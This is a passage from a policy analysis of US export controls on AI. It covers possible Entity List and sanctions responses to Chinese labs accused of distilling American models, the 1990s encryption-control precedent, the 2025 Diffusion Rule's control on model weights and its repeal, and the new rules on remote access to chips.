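IAPS argues that the laboratories knew they were breaking the developers' terms and went ahead because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of what they took. A listing might change that calculation, whereas closing their accounts doesn't. A listing also serves as a warning to cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment sellers that dealing with the company is risky. Some of them may stay away even where the law would let them trade, so the warning could do more damage than the licence requirement.

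The obvious objection to further restrictions is that they would block little that isn't already blocked. BIS already bars exports of the best chips to China, and the laboratories have found other ways to use them. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody may export to China. A second prohibition is unlikely to hinder a company that has already got round the first. Zhipu's record also supports this objection.

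But while BIS is willing to license the H200, the laboratories could still lose access to it by being listed. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of these chips could reach China's leading AI companies. A listing hurts a laboratory more when controls on the rest of China are looser, because its rivals can then buy what it can't.

A listed company may also be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS had to name ten Zhipu companies individually. In September 2025 it introduced a rule that automatically extends a listing to any company at least half owned by a listed one, but it then suspended the rule until November 2026.

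China could also retaliate. In June 2026 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). They included the defence manufacturer Oshkosh Defense and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The ministry was responding to Washington, which had added Chinese companies to a list, separate from the Entity List, of businesses linked to the Chinese military. A stronger response could hurt American arms, car and chip manufacturers, which need minerals that China controls. Still, fear of retaliation doesn't always stop Washington, since it went ahead with those listings.

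Holding back a listing can also be useful in negotiations. China does something similar with its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies, which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of measures against certain American companies by only two months. Because the extension is short, China can still use the threat of restoring the measures in negotiations.

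The United States can trade away existing listings too, so it doesn't have to keep a company off the list to have something to offer. The Federal Register notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to make cooperation on energy easier.

Delaying a listing is a good bargaining tactic only if the other side knows what it must do to avoid being listed. The delay over DeepSeek was reportedly meant to keep relations calm, which gives DeepSeek no particular reason to stop distilling. The evidence of military use and the committee's reported vote make a fairly strong case for listing DeepSeek. But Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing would reduce distillation less than the developers' own safeguards would.

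### Sanctions under the 2022 Act

IAPS also wants the government to consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 to sanction DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the people who run them. The Act requires much more than the Entity List does. The President must find that a foreign person knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of an American's trade secrets. The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security or economic stability, or be reasonably likely to result in one.

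Knowledge would be easy to prove in the case of the hypothetical Beijing laboratory, because its staff used false names. A trade secret would be much harder to prove. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities, extracted in aggregate, might qualify as one, but admits that this would be a novel interpretation. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate than ordinary answers, so OpenAI's September accusation against Moonshot may be more useful than a count of exchanges. Stolen weights would fit the Act far better than either, because the developer never gives them to customers.

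The government could also struggle to show a threat to national security. It can point to the Chinese army's interest in DeepSeek, but MiniMax, which ran the largest campaign in Anthropic's February report, may have no comparable military connection.

If the President makes the finding, he must impose at least five of the twelve sanctions in the Act and block the property of any individuals he names. The Act also covers anyone who gave "significant financial, material, or technological support" for the theft. That could include an independent account reseller in Singapore, which the blocking sanctions in Huizenga's bill might not cover.

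The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after Congress passed it. The sanctions are mandatory only once the President has identified someone. A President who is delaying Entity List additions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing has the same reason not to identify anyone under the Act.

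## Encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption software. This is the main precedent for controlling AI models, because anyone who has a program or a model's weights can copy them without limit. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000, by which time it had lost in court and foreign companies were selling competing products.

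### A program on the Munitions List

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies relied on reading other countries' messages, so the State Department put strong encryption on the US Munitions List, its catalogue of military items. The list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number. Exporting a stronger program without a licence was a felony.

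In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), he told a House subcommittee that he had written it from the open literature and that others could have done the same. PGP soon spread around the world, and federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had exported it illegally. He said that other people had put it on the internet.

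Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in January 1996 without giving a reason. He had faced up to 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. One prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed (The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*). The decision therefore left open whether posting a program online counts as exporting it.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook that contained complete programs, but not a floppy disk with the same programs on it. Karn sued, and a federal court in Washington upheld the controls. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Zimmermann told a court in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that the publisher had asked the State Department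 to confirm that the book was exempt and had received no answer. Exempting books kept officials from licensing what people could print, but it did little to contain the software, since a foreign reader could scan the pages and compile the program.

### Commerce takes over

In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. His memorandum (White House, 1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), still required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada.

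For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys without an individual licence if they promised to develop "key recovery", which lets officials with legal authority decrypt messages without the user's knowledge. 56-bit keys were already weak, though they have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In 1993 Zimmermann had told Congress about a design for a $1 million machine that could find a 56-bit key in three and a half hours on average. Products with key recovery could use stronger encryption, but foreign customers had an obvious reason not to buy products that let American officials read their messages.

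Under the rule, posting encryption software where foreigners could download it was an export unless the person posting it took precautions to prevent such downloads. The Zimmermann case had left this question open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still uses this definition for encryption software, but for other items, potential access is not a release. BIS could write a similarly broad definition for AI models, but covering API access would require an even broader one, because API users never receive the model.

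*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) also suspended the provisions that could require the government to relax a control when foreign companies sold a comparable product. Commerce could consider foreign substitutes but didn't have to. The order barred officials from treating encryption software as "technology", on the ground that the government was controlling what the software did and not the information in it. By contrast, BIS classified model weights as technology in January 2025, which could make it harder to argue in court that a control on weights has nothing to do with information.

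### The relaxation of 2000

In January 2000 Commerce abandoned most of this system. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to non-government customers after a technical review. Products sold widely at retail could also be exported to governments. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they emailed the bureau a copy or its internet address. Restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

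Foreign competition was one reason for the change. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) describes a 1999 survey that covered 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes that survey as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls, though this is the university's account of its own work. In the 2000 rule, the US government also promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption circulate freely among its members.

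The other likely reason was a lawsuit that the government was losing. The lawsuit probably explains the generous treatment of open-source code better than competition does, because the plaintiff wanted to publish code rather than sell it.

### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, though it later exempted the paper.

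The code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything by itself, because Bernstein had left out a component called a hash function. He wrote it partly to show that the rules were absurd, since they controlled encryption programs but not hash functions, which a programmer could easily turn into encryption programs.

Bernstein sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority held that encryption source code is speech when cryptographers use it to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

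The majority objected mainly to how much discretion officials had. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the applicant couldn't challenge the refusal in court. There was also no deadline for a decision once an application reached the President. The standard for encryption licences is still much the same, and the President still has no deadline.

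The ruling was narrow. The majority wrote that much software surely isn't expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that encryption source code was mainly a tool, because most people who receive it want to hide their messages, not discuss the program. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but not that they should be struck down for everyone.

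The 1999 ruling is no longer binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it that September and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Commerce relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. In October 2002 the government told the judge that it wouldn't enforce several parts of them, according to a press release from Bernstein reproduced in McCullagh's *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (2002). The judge ended the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

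A blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), calls this a deliberate strategy of loosening the rules whenever courts seemed about to strike them down, and promising not to prosecute people the rules still covered. The sequence of events fits that account. Lawyers can still cite the majority's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

The other appeals ruling still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can.

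The judges did not strike down the controls, but sent the case back for a decision under the relaxed rules. They said that a court weighing the government's interest in restricting code should consider what the code does, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it "in a direct and material way". *Junger* binds only federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

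Neither appeals court denied that the government can control the export of code, and Hoefer treats that point as settled by the debates that followed these lawsuits. It is still an open question how much discretion officials can have when the code is also speech, and how strong their evidence of harm must be.

### Published code today

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List, and exporters formally need authorisation for every country except Canada, but most products qualify for an exception. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, publicly available source code is outside the EAR. The publisher has to notify BIS only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods.

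For most other software and technology, the exclusion for published material is simpler. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, such as material in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also covers manuscripts sent to a journal's foreign editors. The exclusion keeps licensing officials out of ordinary publishing, where they would face the same First Amendment objections that Bernstein raised.

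Under a BIS exception, a file on a public website remains subject to the EAR if a 3D printer or similar machine can use it directly to make a gun or its frame. BIS controls these files because of what a machine can do with them, and it could try the same with published model weights.

In court, the government might argue that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, which the Supreme Court has suggested may make a prior restraint lawful. The government didn't make this argument against Bernstein, and it would have been hard to make about four pages of incomplete code. It would be easier to make about a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but the government would still need evidence about that particular model.

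### Comparing encryption with AI models

The *Bernstein* majority protected source code because people write it for other people to read. That reasoning fits model weights poorly, because training produces them automatically and nobody can tell what a model does by reading them. In that respect they are closer to object code. A developer could reply that researchers share weights so that they can be studied with special software. The majority relied on sworn statements about how cryptographers used source code, so similar evidence about weights might persuade a court, although researchers still cannot read weights directly, as they can source code.

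Controls on API access might raise a stronger free-speech objection than controls on exporting weights, because many of a model's answers are ordinary text. The majority in *Bernstein* also said that the First Amendment matters when the government cuts an American speaker off from a foreign audience. But that helps a developer only if a court regards the answers as the developer's speech.

Bernstein and Junger were both trying to publish, whereas the developer of a closed model wants to keep its weights secret. A ban on exporting the weights therefore prevents little that the developer wants to do, and the exclusion for published material doesn't apply. The developer also has good reason to help enforce the ban, unlike Zimmermann, who gave PGP away so that it would spread before the government could restrict encryption at home. A thief who sent weights to Beijing could hardly claim that the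 ban censored his own work.

Nobody, including Zimmermann, could stop someone from using PGP once they had downloaded it, but the developer of a hosted model can close an account or take the whole model offline. Access controls can therefore work long after a model goes on sale, although they can't recover the answers that a distiller has already saved.

The comparison with PGP is much closer for stolen weights, because nobody can recall them. The main difference is that PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while a frontier model needs expensive chips.

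Hoefer sees a serious argument for early controls, because a capability is difficult to recall and officials who wait for proof of danger may act too late. Encryption shows the limits of that argument. The government imposed its controls early, but strong encryption spread anyway because programmers abroad could write it themselves. Building a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than writing encryption software, so controls on AI might delay its spread for longer. But foreign customers who can't use an American model may already choose a Chinese open-weight one.

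William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at Commerce, similarly argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls on encryption and several other technologies encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. The 805 products in the 1999 survey are consistent with this, though some foreign companies would have made encryption products anyway.

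Law-abiding companies and users bore much of the burden of the encryption controls. Zimmermann told Congress that a Boeing executive who took a laptop to the Paris air show and used PGP to email his office in Seattle may have committed a federal crime. A criminal abroad could download the program. American software companies lost sales, and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that some said they avoided public criticism because they depended on the regulators' goodwill. An AI developer that needs a licence to serve foreign customers would have the same reason to avoid criticising its regulators.

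### Intrusion software, 2013–2021

Controls on hacking tools caused similar problems for honest users. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict products for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it. Intrusion software gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device works. The members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

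BIS proposed an American version in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, many from alarmed security researchers and technology companies. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation might itself count as controlled technology. A researcher in Texas could have needed a licence to report a flaw to a manufacturer in India or to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the next office. The proposal also covered tools that companies use to test their own defences. It would have slowed the people who repair software without stopping criminals, who would have ignored it.

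BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the US government asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 with a broad exception for legitimate cybersecurity work. The rule kept tighter limits on sales to certain governments, including China's.

A broad control on AI models could cause the same trouble, because foreign employees and outside researchers help developers find weaknesses in their models. BIS could exempt that work based on its purpose, as it did in 2021. But someone distilling a model can also claim to be testing its security, so the developer would still have to find out who was querying it.

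## The 2025 rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List only once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or Diffusion Rule, took legal effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed 4E091.

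### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more arithmetic operations. The count included fine-tuning and any other later training, but not collecting and preparing the data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

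BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored models trained with less compute around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier.

The rule had two exclusions:

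- Published weights needed no licence. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result secret, up to a limit. The limit was 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. Developers could judge this themselves or ask BIS.

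BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to steal a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download.

### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every country, including allies. BIS would normally refuse an application if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Several NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal, were not among the 18.

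Companies headquartered in the listed places could use an exception instead of applying for a licence. They could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, if the facility met certain security conditions. The rule also exempted these companies' permanent employees from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese engineer on an American developer's regular staff could work with the weights in California. The exemption didn't cover short-term contractors.

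BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad. It treated a data centre as a kind of factory, so if the main equipment was advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR, the weights produced there were subject to the EAR too. A French company that trained a model in Paris on Nvidia's best chips would have needed a licence or an exception to send the weights to Brazil. This requirement would still have applied if the company had then trained the model further on Chinese chips.

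### Three models copied abroad

Suppose American developers have three models. Model A has published weights, no published model is better, and matching its performance takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Models B and C are closed. B took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and C took 5 × 10²⁶. The table shows what the rule would have required of an honest exporter.

| Copied to | Model A | Model B | Model C |
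|---|---|---|---|
| A British company's data centre in London | No licence | No licence | No licence if the facility meets the security conditions |
| The developer's own servers in Kuala Lumpur | No licence | No licence | No licence if the facility meets the security conditions |
| A Malaysian telecommunications company in Kuala Lumpur | No licence | No licence | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
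| The hypothetical Beijing laboratory | No licence | Usually no licence | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |

Model B is above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but 4E091 does not cover it because Model A has been published. Model B is still subject to the EAR because its weights are secret, and it would probably be classified as EAR99. An exporter would still need a licence to send it to a listed company such as Zhipu. If a developer trained Model A further and kept the new version private, the developer could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ additional operations before 4E091 applied.

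### What the rule would have done about theft

The rule would mainly have made the theft of Model C an export offence wherever the thief sent it. Prosecutors wouldn't have had to show that the recipient was on a list or worked for the army, which they usually must do without 4E091. But an intruder who took Model B to the Beijing laboratory would not have broken any licence requirement.

The security conditions were meant to prevent theft, and some were strict. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the rule, gives them in full. Data centres had to meet a demanding federal security standard, have an outside assessor confirm this every year, and keep windows out of the rooms with the main servers. They could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, its military or a company on the Entity List. Former employees of other Chinese companies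 needed extra vetting. The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used.

Another condition required the operator to limit the output rate of every interface through which someone might reach the weights, even indirectly. If the limit was high enough for the weights to be extracted within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-secured API. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes, or roughly 16,000 tokens of text, per second. A popular model probably produces far more than that across all its users, so its API would have needed the extra protection.

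These conditions applied only to weights stored abroad. A developer that kept its best model entirely in the United States had no new duty under 4E091 to protect it, although an intruder in Beijing can attack a server in Virginia as easily as a server in London. The rule would have punished theft from a US server but would have done little to prevent it.

The rule would also not have restricted distillation. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that users worldwide would keep their access through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". Under the security guidelines, API access would become prohibited only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. BIS wanted foreign customers to benefit from the models without holding the weights. Withholding the weights was a reasonable way to prevent the loss of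 a whole model, but the Beijing laboratory could have sent its millions of prompts without violating the rule.

The provision on foreign-trained weights would also have done little about the laboratory's distilled model. Even if the model was large enough and trained on American chips, the laboratory could have used it in Beijing without exporting or transferring it to anyone. The laboratory could also have escaped the control by publishing the weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models.

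### Weaknesses of the compute threshold

Training compute was already a doubtful measure of a model's ability when BIS adopted it. DeepSeek released R1 five days after BIS published the rule. By DeepSeek's own figures, the base model behind R1 used 37 billion parameters to process each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, for a model that rivalled some of the best American ones.

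Newer designs may have weakened the measure further. If Zhipu is right that GLM-5.4 matches models about three to four times its size, and they all trained on the same amount of text, GLM-5.4 needed about a quarter to a third as many training operations. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason longer before it replies, which the rule didn't count because it isn't training.

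BIS had claimed only that more compute improves a model if the design stays the same. That can be true even as better designs make an old threshold obsolete. The threshold would probably still have covered the largest American models, because their developers keep increasing the scale of training, but it would have missed small models good enough to be worth stealing.

Distillation makes this problem worse. Nathan Lambert's highest estimate for all the exchanges in Anthropic's February 2026 report was 400 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, or 0.24 per cent of the threshold. The operations used to train Claude apparently wouldn't count, because Claude's answers are training data and the rule excluded data collection. A small, lawfully distilled model such as Google's Gemini Flash could also stay under the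 threshold while keeping much of its teacher's ability, and a thief could take it without breaking a licence requirement.

The exclusion for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model has a different problem, which is that it depends on what other companies publish. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exclusion had no effect yet. By July 2026 Moonshot had published Kimi K3, which Moonshot ranked below only two of the American models in its comparison. Under the rule, such a release could have removed many American closed models from control. If K3 was distilled from Fable, as the White House says, the distillation of one American model would have helped remove controls on others.

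BIS intended the exclusion to move in this way. A good argument for this is that requiring a licence for a model no better than a free download delays the exporter and protects very little. But a closed model that is weaker on average may still be much better at one dangerous task, such as finding flaws in software, and a thief might want it for that ability alone.

The wording was also faulty, because BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best published one, but the text compared the number of training operations rather than the models' abilities. A closed model trained unusually efficiently could therefore be exempt even if it was better than anything published, and one trained inefficiently could stay controlled even if it was worse than the best published model. The number of operations needed to match a given model also falls as methods improve,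 and the rule didn't specify whose methods to use.

BIS could avoid most of these difficulties by testing what models can do, or by naming the models it wants to control, as it did with two models in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. To guard against theft, it could also cover more models. Developers rarely want to give their closed weights to anyone, so a control that is too broad would burden them little if it let them use their own servers abroad.

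### Why the rule ended

The Trump administration criticized the Diffusion Rule as a whole. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping them would keep the United States ahead in AI, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). American companies and allied governments had also objected to the rule.

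These objections are strongest against the rule's limits on chips, which capped how much computing power most countries could buy. They are much weaker against 4E091, because foreign customers could still use every American model through an API, and the leading developers mostly didn't offer their weights for sale. The best argument against 4E091 is that it would have hindered companies in places such as Poland and India that wanted to run an American model on their own machines, perhaps to keep their data at home. Some of them might have chosen a Chinese open-weight model instead.

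The Biden administration justified 4E091 by arguing that a single leak of model weights, for instance to a terrorist organisation, could be irreversible. BIS therefore wanted to review transfers even to friendly countries. The risk of an irreversible leak is a good reason to control weights, even if the threshold has faults.

Formally ending the rule took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Warren had asked GAO to examine the May 2025 announcement. On 12 May 2026, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

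A developer that exported weights covered by 4E091 in this period was therefore relying on Commerce's promise not to enforce the law. A thief who sent such weights to Beijing would formally have violated a licence requirement, but his lawyer could have pointed out that Commerce had told its own staff to ignore it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) notes that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that its older controls still applied. Those controls were substantial for chips, but no earlier entry covered weights.

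The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the provisions the interim rule removed. BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule's chip provisions, including an exception for manufacturers, and could have kept the entry for weights in the same way.

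### What governs closed weights now

Closed weights no longer have an ECCN of their own. Those in the United States or of American origin are still subject to the EAR, but most are probably EAR99, unless a particular model contains technology that another entry controls. An exporter now needs a licence mainly in these cases:

- The recipient is on the Entity List with an entry that covers all items subject to the EAR, as Zhipu's does.
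- The exporter knows that the weights are for a prohibited end use, such as military intelligence in China or Russia.
- The destination is under a broad embargo, as Cuba and North Korea are.
- BIS has told the exporter by letter that it needs a licence.

An American developer could therefore generally send its best closed model to an unlisted civilian laboratory in Beijing without a licence, although it would need one to send the advanced chips to run it. Developers are unlikely to do this voluntarily, but an intruder who copied the weights there would probably not break a licence requirement either, so prosecutors would have to rely on the laws against hacking and trade-secret theft.

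BIS could restore a control on weights without settling the dispute about API access. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, unlike answering a prompt. BIS could add an entry to the control list. ECRA also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and BIS cited that power in its letter to Anthropic.

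The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that if BIS now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. But letters are a narrow defence against weight theft, because a letter to one company does not change the rules for any other developer's weights. A public entry on the control list would cover every developer's weights and give foreign companies advance notice that accepting a stolen copy is an offence.

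## Remote access to chips and cloud services

The rule that removed the control on model weights in November 2026 also restricted the renting of advanced American chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, which BIS had left alone for years. BIS had to do this indirectly because it had told exporters since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet isn't an export. The same reasoning supports the view that API access isn't an export either.

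### Why a service isn't an export

Suppose an engineer in Warsaw pays to use a simulation program on an American company's server in Ohio. She uploads her measurements, and the server runs the calculation and returns the results. The EAR control exports of items, and the company hasn't sent her one, because the server and the program both stay in Ohio.

BIS developed this position in advisory opinions, its written answers to exporters' questions. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud or a grid of linked machines is not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If a customer's files contain controlled technology, the customer is responsible for any export of them, because the provider supplies only computing capacity.

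In 2011 BIS applied the same logic to the provider's staff. The provider doesn't make a deemed export when a foreign administrator sees customers' files while maintaining the system, because the provider isn't the exporter. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. According to Wiley, BIS also found in several opinions that a company isn't exporting when it lets foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they can't download the program and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

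In its 2016 rule on definitions, BIS confirmed its position on services and added an exemption for certain encrypted files. A company can send unclassified technology or software abroad, or store it there, without this counting as an export, if the files are encrypted strongly enough all the way from sender to recipient. The company must also not deliberately store them in Russia or a country in Country Group D:5. BIS again applied the test of whether a foreign person gets something they can read or keep.

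The opinions on hosted software are the closest precedent for API access. A customer of a closed model receives neither the weights nor the code that runs the model. By BIS's reasoning, the developer therefore exports nothing when the model answers a prompt, unless the answer contains controlled technology. BIS took a different view in June 2026, when it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models.

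Even under this position, a provider exports anything it sends to a customer, such as a program for the customer's own computer. In May 2025 BIS also warned that exporting chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the exporter knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A laboratory in Beijing training models for ordinary commercial use could still rent as many chips as it could pay for.

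### Renting instead of owning

The reasoning applies less well to chips than to the program in Ohio. A company that rents a simulation program gets some results, but a laboratory that rents 10,000 chips for a year can train the same model as if it owned them, and it keeps the model.

BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for delivery to a third country. A Chinese company therefore couldn't freely buy a cluster of these chips in Malaysia, but it could rent one from a Malaysian owner. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was doing this through a company called Aolani Cloud. Aolani was installing about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of its previous hardware. Because a single customer was behind so much of the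 project, renting differed little from owning in practice. Alibaba was reportedly training its Qwen models in South-East Asia for the same reason.

BIS had begun to address remote access through conditions on the licences it issued. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200 chips to China requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Malaysian company generally needed no licence to buy chips better than the H200, so it did not have to meet these conditions.

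### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could solve the problem directly by giving BIS the power to license remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) to do this in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. Lawler argued that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

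ECRA lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The bill would add remote access to that list. It defines remote access, in essence, as a foreign person using a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The bill wouldn't by itself require a licence for anything. BIS would still have to decide which items and users to cover.

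The wording easily fits rented chips. It could also fit a model API, because ECRA counts software and technology as items, and a customer in Beijing who queries a model in Virginia is using software remotely. The government would no longer have to show that the model's technology had been revealed to the customer, which is the weak point in the argument that an answer is a "release". A developer could argue that the customer has access only to the answers, not to the model. That reading is reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the statute refers to access through a cloud service, since customers of such a service usually use a machine without receiving it.

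Even on the broad reading, BIS would have to do more before it could control an API. Model weights no longer have an ECCN, so a rule limited to items on the Commerce Control List wouldn't cover them. BIS could add a new entry for weights, or it might argue that anyone who queries a model is remotely using the chips it runs on, which are on the list. But that argument would cover every chatbot user in China, so BIS would need a threshold to make it workable.

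Supporters of the bill mostly talk about chips, but the House Select Committee on the CCP sees the same loophole "at the model layer". It wants the government to treat remote access to controlled computing power or to model capability as equivalent to an export. The committee believed BIS could already impose some restrictions on cloud access without the bill, and recommended it mainly as a simpler legal basis for doing so.

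The Senate had apparently not passed H.R. 2683 by mid-November, when ABC News reported only that the House had passed it. Senators had other proposals before them, including one to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and another to have Commerce track chips after export. Like Huizenga's bill on model theft, H.R. 2683 will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it hasn't become law.

### How the November rule controls a service without licensing it

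BIS's interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does not depend on the bill, because it requires a licence for the chip rather than for leasing access to it. Whether the chip needs a licence depends on how it will be used. The EAR have long contained such end-use controls, for example on items for missiles, and BIS has now added one for data centres that serve certain foreign companies.

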